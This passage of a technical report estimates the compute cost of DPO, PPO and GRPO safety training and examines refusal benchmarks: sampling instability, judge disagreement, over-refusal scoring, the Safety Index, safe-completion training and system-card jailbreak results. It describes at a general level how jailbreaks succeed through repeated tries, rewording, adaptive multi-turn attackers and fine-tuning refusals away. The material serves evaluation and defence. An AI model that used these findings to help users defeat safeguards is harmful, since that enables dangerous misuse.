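| **FLOPs per token** | **6N** | **8N** | **10N** | **22N** |
| Bytes of memory per parameter | 16 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Memory for 8 billion parameters | 128 GB | 144 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |

DPO processes both answers in a pair. If they are equally long, it takes about 2.7 times (16/6) as much compute per prompt as SFT on the chosen answer alone. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its scores once and store them, and training then takes only 6N FLOPs per token. Over a single epoch this saves memory but no FLOPs, because the reference model must still process every answer once. Over three epochs the total falls from 24N to 20N FLOPs per token.

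PPO's value model predicts, partway through an answer, what reward the finished answer will get. This prediction is the baseline for judging whether the answer did better than expected. A value model the same size as the policy takes as much compute to train as the policy does, so many developers use smaller reward and value models. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with reward and value models of 6 billion parameters each, which reduces PPO's compute to about 12N.

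GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so it needs no value model. Limozin and colleagues count 8N for each token it samples. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same figure and adds 2N if a reference model runs. Neither count includes a pass to record the policy's earlier probabilities. That pass is redundant when each batch of answers leads to only one update, and PPO could then skip it too.

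The memory figures use an accounting rule from *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, while a frozen model needs 2. The intermediate results of each pass take additional memory. Full training of an 8-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100, whichever preference-training method is used. Developers either split the model over several GPUs or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB and can also serve as the reference model when the add-ons are switched off. LoRA also reduces the compute for the backward pass by up to 2N operations per token.

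### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 20,000 safety pairs and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them for one epoch. Each pair has 1,500 tokens, counting both answers and the prompt in front of each. The compute for DPO is

20,000 × 1,500 × 8 × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about 40% of its peak, would need 4,800 seconds, or 1.3 hours. Because of the memory limit, full training would more likely run on four GPUs for 20 minutes.

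RLHF on the same data starts by fitting a reward model. If that model also has 8 billion parameters, fitting it takes 6N FLOPs per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in total, which is three quarters of the compute DPO needs. PPO then trains the policy. If it samples one answer for each of the 20,000 prompts, and each prompt and answer together have 750 tokens, this adds 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. On the same assumptions, the whole procedure would take a little under three hours, about twice as long as DPO.

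Actual reinforcement learning runs take far more compute than that because they sample far more answers. Li and colleagues ran PPO for 300 steps with 1,024 answers per step, or about 307,000 answers. At 750 tokens per answer on the 8-billion-parameter model, a run of that size with all four models would take 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 21 times as much as the DPO run. It would use 2.75 times as much compute per token and process 7.7 times as many tokens.

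A developer can sometimes stop training much earlier and keep most of the gain. Limozin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, first with SFT and then with GRPO. Its average score was 52.2 after SFT, 55.6 after 50 steps of GRPO and 57.0 after 500 steps. The 50-step run, which used five times the learning rate of the 500-step run, achieved about 70% of the gain with roughly a tenth of the sampling. It used 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, half as much as the SFT. It is unknown whether refusal behavior also stabilizes this early.

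### Why sampling is slow

FLOP counts understate the time sampling takes. A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it has to generate a new answer one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

Li and colleagues timed the parts of a training step in their PPO run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics using eight A100s. A typical step took 582 seconds. Generating the answers took 181 seconds, and processing the same tokens with the value model took 38. By the formula, both jobs need 2N FLOPs per token, but generation took nearly five times as long. It accounted for 11% of the step's FLOPs and 31% of its time. Updating the policy took 160 seconds, and updating the value model took 151.

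Longer answers make the imbalance worse. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used in each stage of Olmo 3's development. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the answers sampled during RLVR averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them used 87% of the energy of the model's DPO and RLVR stages combined. The GPUs that updated the model sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for answers.

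A learned reward model also uses compute. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, each token takes 6 billion FLOPs to generate, 14 billion to score and 18 billion to update the policy. The reward model therefore uses 37% of the compute, and updates use 47%. If a simple program did the scoring instead, updates would use 75%.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained policies of this size with both kinds of judge on roughly equal budgets. In the runs that scored highest on their own training reward, updates took about 72% of the compute with rule-based judges and 44% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. These shares match the arithmetic closely partly by luck, because Wilhelm and Kao used LoRA and deliberately varied the split.

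The extra reward model raised accuracy very little in that experiment. The best policy trained with it answered 71.4% of 500 mathematics questions correctly, compared with 70.8% for the best policy trained on a plain right-or-wrong check, a difference of three questions. Refusal training is harder to do without a learned judge, because no simple program can check whether an answer gives harmful help.

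### Measured runs

Measured times include everything the formula leaves out, such as waiting, data transfer and small batches. The table converts the reported times to GPU-hours.

| Training run | GPU type | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, text extraction | H100 | 11.0 |
| DPO, text extraction | H100 | 32.6 |
| GRPO, text extraction | H100 | about 160 to 320 |
| PPO, mathematics, 4 billion parameters | A100 | 388 |
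| The same with a frozen value model | A100 | 281 |
| DPO for safety, 7 to 8 billion parameters | H100 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| DPO for safety, 70 to 72 billion parameters | H100 | 1.3 to 10.2 |

The text-extraction runs come from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026), which trained models to find the statements on which two articles agree or conflict. All three methods used LoRA and three epochs. DPO took 3.0 times as long as SFT, close to the 2.7 the formula predicts. The runs took much longer than the worked example because they used about 17,000 training examples, each containing two whole articles or reviews, and the GPU processed them one at a time.

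GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs, which is 5 to 10 times the GPU-hours of DPO. It sampled eight answers per prompt and ran a reference model, so by the formula it needs 80N for every 6N that SFT needs, or 13 times as much. The measured ratio was between 15 and 29, and slow sampling could explain the difference. SFT used the least compute of the three and improved the models most on this task, though that is little evidence about refusals.

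The PPO run used about 1.2 billion tokens. A program checked the answers and there was no KL penalty, so the run needed neither a reward model nor a reference model and used 18N FLOPs per token instead of 22N. The total was 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 6 × 10¹³ per second on each GPU, which is a fifth of an A100's peak speed. A developer who plans for 40% of peak speed could therefore need about twice the expected time.

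Li and colleagues saved 107 GPU-hours by freezing a value model from an earlier run and using it as the judge as well. Average accuracy on four test sets fell only slightly, from 41.8% to 41.1%. But the earlier run had taken 939 GPU-hours. Some of that compute went to producing the starting policy, but a developer who needed only the value model would have to reuse it about nine times to save as much compute as the run took. A simpler way to save compute is to limit answer length. Lowering the maximum from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens cut ordinary PPO from 388 to 327 GPU-hours and reduced average validation accuracy by less than two points.

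Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did the safety runs on the Egida dataset. They put the price of their largest runs at $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones, or about $2 per GPU-hour. By the formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on even 6,410 pairs of 1,500 tokens should take only 0.4 hours, but the longest run took 1.6 hours. Longer pairs or lower GPU efficiency could account for the difference. A developer who already has the pairs can train a small model to refuse more jailbreak templates for about $3.

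### The share of the whole budget

OpenAI's 2022 figures for InstructGPT are the usual evidence that preference training takes much less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for RLHF. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.) SFT and RLHF together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

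Morrison and colleagues recently measured the GPU-hours used in Olmo 3's final training runs. The table lists these hours and also gives post-training as a percentage of the base model's hours.

| Olmo 3 size | Shared base | Instruct post-training | Think post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 246,513 | 4,169 (1.7%) | 10,046 (4.1%) |
| 32 billion | 1,120,912 | 7,128 (0.6%) | 96,561 (8.6%) |

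The shared base includes a round of SFT on written reasoning, so these percentages are slightly low. Even so, post-training took no larger a share for an ordinary chat model than for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has grown instead. Post-training the large Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training its Instruct counterpart, and nearly all of the difference came from RLVR, which uses no preference pairs.

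That growth may continue. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Spending most of it on pretraining worked best when the budget was small, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. The experiments tested reasoning, so they don't show that refusals would benefit from the same shift.

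Safety training uses a small part of the energy for post-training, which is itself a small share of the total. Morrison and colleagues report energy use by stage, not by purpose, so their figures allow only a rough estimate for safety. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model used 5,659 kWh, of which RLVR took 4,343, leaving about 1,300 kWh for SFT and DPO together. About 1.5% of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from the safety source CoCoNot. If the large model used the same mix and the pairs were of average length, training on them took less than 20 kWh. Other safety examples, including those in the SFT data, would raise the figure, but even a hundred times as much would be only about 0.1% of the 1.5 million kWh used to train the base model.

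So compute is unlikely to be why developers include few safety pairs. More plausible reasons are the risk of over-refusal, the difficulty of writing good pairs, and competition with other goals for the same model.

### Producing and judging the pairs

The compute figure for a training run excludes the compute needed to create the preference pairs. Many recipes generate both answers in each pair with the model being trained, which can take more compute than the training itself. Suppose the model answers each harmful prompt three times, and one prompt in five yields both a usable refusal and an unsafe answer. To get 20,000 pairs, the developer needs 100,000 prompts and 300,000 answers. At 750 tokens each, an 8-billion-parameter model uses 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to write the answers, and a judge of the same size uses as much again to read them. Generating and judging the answers together take nearly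 four times as much compute as the DPO run, or about 18 times as much with a 70-billion-parameter judge.

The yield also falls as the model improves, because a model that refuses nearly every request produces few unsafe answers to use as rejected examples. A second round of training on the model's own answers would therefore need more samples per pair than the first.

Labels from AI models reduce the cost of human annotation, but Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that they leave reinforcement learning as computationally complex as before. Using AI labels also moves part of the expense from wages to compute. Morrison and colleagues count about 4.9 million GPU-hours for generating Olmo 3's synthetic data, which was used for SFT, DPO and the selection of RLVR prompts. The data generation ran on slower chips than the H100s used for training, so the GPU-hours aren't directly comparable. But it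 emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs, including pretraining.

### Testing, failed attempts and new releases

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept accounts for their whole project as well as for single runs:

| Work | Runs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO training | 270 | 735 kWh |
| Safety evaluation | 1,048 | 1,524 kWh |
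| Tests of general ability | 58 | 171 kWh |

Testing the models for safety used twice as much energy as training them. The attacks were fixed templates, each of which needs only one answer from the model and a verdict from the judge. Adaptive attacks would have used even more energy, since a suffix search over 200 requests alone takes 3 to 10 GPU-hours, more than it took to train any of the small models. Human red-teaming also adds wages, which FLOP counts don't include.

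The 270 training runs behind four released models are not unusual. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3, excluding data generation. For DPO the figure was 97%, because the final runs were short and the team tried many alternatives. Each GPU-hour in a final DPO run came with about 33 GPU-hours of experiments. At that rate, the worked example would take about 46 GPU-hours instead of 1.3. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for 10% to 23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies.

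Developers repeat much of this work for every release. Pairs built from one model's answers fit that model best, so a new base model needs new pairs, tuning and tests. An updated model may need them too, because further training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Developers can reuse the harmful prompts and the testing software, but attackers learn from old releases, so an old set of attacks becomes less informative over time.

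A software fault can waste compute without anyone noticing. Limozin and colleagues found one in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use. From September 2024, the optimiser received gradients from only the first part of each batch if a developer split batches into several parts and kept the optimiser's data in ordinary memory to save GPU memory. A run that split each batch into four parts computed gradients for all four but used only those from the first. Fixing the fault raised a model's average score after SFT from 48.3 to 53.4. Several published methods had seemed better than ordinary training partly because researchers compared them with models affected by the fault.

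The fault could affect programs that researchers commonly use for SFT and DPO, including TRL and OpenRLHF. Limozin and colleagues warn that it may have distorted results in other fields. They don't name any safety studies, but a comparison of SFT with another method is worth rechecking if only the SFT run used the faulty setting.

### Reasoning before a refusal

Training happens once per release, but a model that reasons before it answers uses extra compute on every request. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOPs, the same as generating one during training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a 50-token refusal takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. If the model first writes 500 tokens of reasoning about whether the request is harmful, the total is 11 times as high.

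The reasoning takes little compute per request, but the total grows quickly. Five hundred extra tokens take 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, so after 240,000 requests the reasoning has used as much compute as the whole DPO run in the worked example. A service with a million requests a day would reach that total in about six hours. Most of this compute would go to harmless requests, because the model has to reason about each request before either answering or refusing.

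If a developer already wants the model to reason, for mathematics or programming, a few sentences of reasoning about safety take little extra compute. The compute is harder to justify if refusing is the reasoning's only purpose, especially since the evidence on safety is mixed. Reasoning made models less safe in Latif and colleagues' tests but safer in Hu and colleagues'.

A system-level classifier with 8 billion parameters uses as many FLOPs to read 500 tokens as a model of the same size uses to write 500 tokens of reasoning. But the classifier can read all the tokens at once, which was nearly five times as fast in Li and colleagues' measurements. A smaller classifier would need proportionally less compute. To catch harmful output, the classifier must read the model's answer as well as the request, so long answers increase the compute it needs even when nobody is attacking.

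## Benchmarks of how consistently models refuse

A refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to answer. It depends not only on the model but also on which prompts the benchmark contains, how many times the tester asks each one, and who or what judges the answers.

Two tests with the same name can differ in how they present requests and grade responses. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests and uses its own classifier as the judge. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard has a version of HarmBench that gives models the requests without any attack method and uses a different grader. A model could therefore score very well on one and badly on the other.

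Plain requests have also become an easy test. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, compared four models, and three of them refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench prompts. At that level, the differences between models are no larger than the errors a judge can make.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested 27 models with one question per prompt and no second attempt after a refusal. It describes every figure as a lower bound because an ordinary user who is refused will try again within minutes. The point about persistence is fair, but the figures aren't strict lower bounds, since a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones pushes them up.

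### Asking the same question twenty times

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and changing it produces a new random sample.

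Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 plainly worded harmful prompts, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its answers did not all receive the same label.

| Model | Answers that were refusals | Prompts that flipped in 20 answers | Flipped in 5 answers, temperature 0 | Flipped in 5 answers, temperature 1 |
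|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Gemma was the most consistent model and also refused the least. High consistency therefore does not show that a model is safe, because a model that always complied would also be perfectly consistent.

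Some prompts flipped even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of prompts. Larsen attributes this mainly to rounding differences when a GPU processes many requests together.

The range of 18% to 28% makes the models look more erratic than they are, because many of the flips are between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average share of prompts that flip from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance lowers it to 17.8%.

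Consistency also depends on the subject of the request. In a closer look at Llama, with a different judge, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. About 100 of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, and they seem to make up most of the roughly 125 unstable prompts in the set (the counts by category add up to slightly more than that total). None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Llama's answers apparently vary most on whether it may reproduce copyrighted text, which people also disagree about, and much less on requests that nearly everyone would want it to refuse.

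Testing each prompt once is good enough for estimating a model's average refusal rate, but it is a poor basis for saying that the model refuses a particular request. Larsen concludes that such testing is unreliable, because a single answer from Llama matched the majority label for that prompt only 92.5% of the time. But even if Llama were equally likely to refuse or comply on every prompt where its answers varied, a refusal rate based on one answer to each of 876 prompts would typically vary by only about one percentage point from run to run.

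The majority label is also the wrong standard for a dangerous request. If a model refuses a prompt 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", yet a user who keeps asking will soon get an answer. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs produced full compliance at least once. Among those pairs, the median expected number of tries before the first success was two.

The other 87% of combinations produced no full compliance in 20 answers. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a prompt that works 3% of the time is still more likely than not to fail 20 times in a row.

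### Why a hundred tries are not independent

For 100 independent tries with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A rate near 1% is realistic for a current model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of yielding to a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons. The same formula would put the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at 76%.

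The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average failure rate is still 1%, but a hundred tries at each request succeed on only 1% of them. What the tester needs is the average, over all requests i, of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K

where pᵢ is the chance that request i works on one try and K is the number of tries. For a given average failure rate, the result gets smaller as the requests differ more from one another.

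In a test published in December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, gave 15 open models 735 harmful requests about cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations, taken from real conversations. The models acted as agents in a sandbox with no internet connection, and each attempted every request five times. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, and with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. If every run had independently had a 15% chance of compliance, the models would have complied at least once with 56% of requests.

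Part of that gap comes from averaging over models whose compliance rates range from 3.6% of runs for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. But the gap also appears within a single model. MiniMax complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests, while the formula predicts 95%. The 44.2% and 68.3% figures would both result if the model complied 64% of the time with about 69% of the requests and never with the rest. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but MiniMax must refuse a sizable share of the requests nearly every time.

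So the 63% in the worked example is probably too high for someone who keeps sending the same text, but it can be too low for someone who rewords the text after each refusal, because a new wording can succeed where the old one had no chance. Arena's test had no human in the conversation to reword the text.

### How far judges disagree

Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. That sounds high, but most of the answers were plain refusals, and two judges who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed 71% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

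κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) ≈ 0.62

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By the usual conventions 0.62 is substantial, but the judges often disagreed about which answers fully complied, and those answers matter most. Llama labelled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%. Both judges gave that label to 41% of the answers that at least one of them had labelled full compliance.

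The choice of judge can therefore change a model's measured failure rate by half, even when the answers and the judge's written instructions stay the same. Larsen had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

A judge model can also label identical answers differently. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times at temperature 0, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels for nine of them. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, so setting the judge's temperature to 0 would probably reduce this noise.

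Simpler judges can be much less accurate. Keyword matching greatly overstated the success of the translation attack tested by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues. It can also understate an attack's success by counting an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. Classifiers trained to detect harm don't depend on set phrases, but Llama Guard 3's labels still differed from people's judgments on about a fifth of the answers that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked.

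For agents, the judge also has to check the model's actions as well as its final message. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model refused only after it had taken an action. Some of those actions may have been harmless first steps, such as listing files, but the final message alone can't be used to tell whether they were.

A model's first step strongly predicted whether it complied. Models complied in 26.9% of the runs they began with a tool call and in 2.1% of those they began with text. The opening text is probably often the refusal itself, so this difference doesn't show that making agents write something first would prevent most of the harm.

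### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A benchmark needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate and never switch between refusing and complying. The harmless prompts need to be ones that a very cautious model might refuse, which rules out questions about the weather, for example.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a benchmark of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. When both prompts in a pair contain the same alarming word, a model that refuses or complies based on that word alone will get one of them wrong.

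The two kinds of error need separate scores. With XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything gets 44% right, and a model that answers everything gets 56%. A single accuracy figure would rank the reckless model above the useless one simply because of how many prompts there are of each kind. One simple remedy is to subtract the over-refusal rate from the refusal rate:

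J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

Both of those extreme models then score 0, and only a model that tells the two kinds apart can approach 1.

XSTest is now too easy for many models, and Stanford AIMS Lab marks it as saturated. The harder subset of OR-Bench still shows large differences, such as the gap between DPO and Suan in Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments. Over-refusal also affects agents, such as the SecAlign models that Li and Zhao trained.

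A lookalike prompt is a good test only if it has been correctly judged harmless. It may be impossible to tell from the text whether a question about a poison comes from a novelist or a poisoner, and in that case neither answering nor refusing is clearly an error.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December 2026 that combines both sides in one score. Artificial Analysis is a company that benchmarks AI models, and it developed an accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft. The index has five parts:

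- FORTRESS-AA, based on a public benchmark about threats to national security and public safety
- CyberSecEval-AA, also adapted from a public test, which concerns cybersecurity
- Iris Safety-AA, another of the four public evaluations
- OR-Bench-AA, for over-refusal
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques

The score is a weighted mean of the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests and the rate at which it answers harmless requests about the same types of harm. Artificial Analysis gives refusal more weight because of the severity of the harms. The index initially covers only harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. If Larsen's results for copyright are a guide, leaving out these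 subjects should also make the scores more stable.

The type of mean greatly affects the score of a model that refuses everything. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of two thirds and answering harmless ones has a weight of one third, an ordinary weighted average gives such a model 67 out of 100, the same as a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low, gives it zero. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones gets about 85 under either. Weighting towards refusal makes sense for requests about weapons, but an ordinary average also rewards a developer for raising refusals of harmless requests by two percentage points if refusals of harmful ones rise by slightly more than one.

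The index tests closed and open models under different conditions. It tests closed models through their makers' services, where a system-level classifier, rather than the model's own training, may block a request or an answer. It runs open models locally, without such classifiers. For example, if a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and a classifier blocks 90% of the rest, the service as a whole refuses 98%.

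Artificial Analysis says that this simulates how a motivated actor could use each model. The difference is reasonable for that purpose, because someone who downloads a model has no reason to add a filter. But it means that a higher score for a closed model is not evidence of better preference training. The setup may even overstate how well open models resist misuse, because a motivated actor with the weights could also fine-tune the refusals away, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2.

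### Training for a safe answer

All these benchmarks count a refusal as the correct response to a harmful request. OpenAI has moved away from that idea in its training, and for GPT-5 it used a method that judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the safety of the user's request (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

For example, when asked a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse, answered in full. It refused outright when asked for the same information in words that sounded more suspicious. A model trained to judge requests by their apparent intent can be steered by rewording them, which is also how many jailbreaks work.

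Safe-completion training begins with SFT on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how safe the response is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

With invented scores, a full and dangerous answer gets 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a harmless overview gets the highest reward, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way to reach the user's goal, so a good refusal can also earn a high reward.

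Multiplying the two scores lets high helpfulness make up for lower safety, so it doesn't strictly enforce the safety policy, although the paper describes it as maximising helpfulness while strictly keeping to that policy. For example, a borderline answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 would get 0.72 and score higher than the harmless overview. The trained model's safety will depend on how steeply the safety score drops as an answer becomes more detailed.

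Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways. One comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other set o3 against GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many respects. For the human evaluation, people who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour:

| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
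|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns are the better evidence about the method, and they show a clear gain in helpfulness at about the same level of safety. With safe completions, the share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe, the worst category, was a third lower.

Automatic grading of responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left them about as safe on openly malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, and the method trains the model to avoid bare refusals, which explains some of the rise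 in helpfulness but not the human preferences.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders put 14.7% of its unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers, its overall rate of seriously harmful answers was less than about a third of o3's. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from safe completions and how much from a stronger model. The prompts came from ordinary use rather than a search for jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to determined attackers.

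### When a lower refusal rate is safer

One model might refuse 90 of 100 dual-use requests and give dangerous detail in response to the other 10. Another might refuse 40, give a harmless overview for 55 and give dangerous detail for 5. The first model refuses more than twice as often as the second, but it also gives dangerous detail twice as often.

A benchmark that scores only refusals would rank these models in reverse order. Keyword matching would be especially misleading because a harmless overview contains no stock refusal phrase. Repeated-sampling tests can also mislead, since they count a model as inconsistent if it refuses once and gives a harmless overview the next time. Larsen's partial answers show how much of the measured inconsistency can depend on how such answers are scored, although they are not equivalent to safe completions because some may contain harmful detail.

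Refusal rates are still a sensible measure when no part of a request has a legitimate answer. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information requested is general. For these requests, and for the narrow set of harms in the Safety Index, a high refusal rate should mostly correspond to a safe model.

For dual-use requests, a benchmark has to score whether each answer would help someone do harm, how serious that harm would be, and how useful the answer is to everyone else. This is harder than judging whether a model refused, and even there two capable judges disagreed about most of the answers that at least one of them called full compliance. Deciding whether a paragraph about virology would help an attacker also takes knowledge that even many human raters lack.

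## Tests of released models by their makers and by outsiders

Most of the evidence about current commercial models comes from system cards, in which developers describe the safety tests of a new release. Some of these tests are run on the model alone and others on the whole service, which can add a system prompt, classifiers and checks on user accounts. Users and attackers normally interact with the whole service, but only tests of the model alone are direct evidence about its training.

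### Jailbreaks against the model alone

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two jailbreak tests, both run without the production safeguards. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The published confidence intervals suggest that each row is based on roughly 400 prompts.

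| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

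The jump in scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra overstates the improvement. The older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to defeat them, and OpenAI warns that their scores don't represent ordinary use. Astra faced attacks tuned to its predecessors. New attacks developed against Astra itself would probably succeed more often, since adaptive attacks have broken published defences that stopped fixed attacks.

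Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training. The published rates combine the two halves, but even if Astra refused every prompt from the other attackers, it must have refused at least 83% of the cybersecurity prompts and about 95% of the high-risk biology prompts from the unfamiliar one. So its resistance isn't limited to the attacks it trained on.

The second test is more demanding. Its attackers talk with the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. When they get n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in training. This result is better evidence of general resistance than the table, though the attackers were OpenAI's own.

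Some of the gains may come from models refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. OpenAI says this may be true of Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, which beat GPT-6 Sol by about 8 points on the cybersecurity prompts. But OpenAI reports that Astra, overall, responds more safely to harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Biology is an exception. In OpenAI's own tests of the model alone, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its over-refusal rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, tested the two models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse and 4.7% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The added safety is probably still worth the extra refusals of harmless requests,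 but biologists will notice them.

Both tests may be sound even though one gave 99.8% and the other 82.9%. SecureBio chose which requests deserved a refusal, and OpenAI's policy may permit some of them. SecureBio also notes that the answers it counts as non-refusals can vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

### Attacks on the whole service

OpenAI also looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It expects any deep learning model to have some, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

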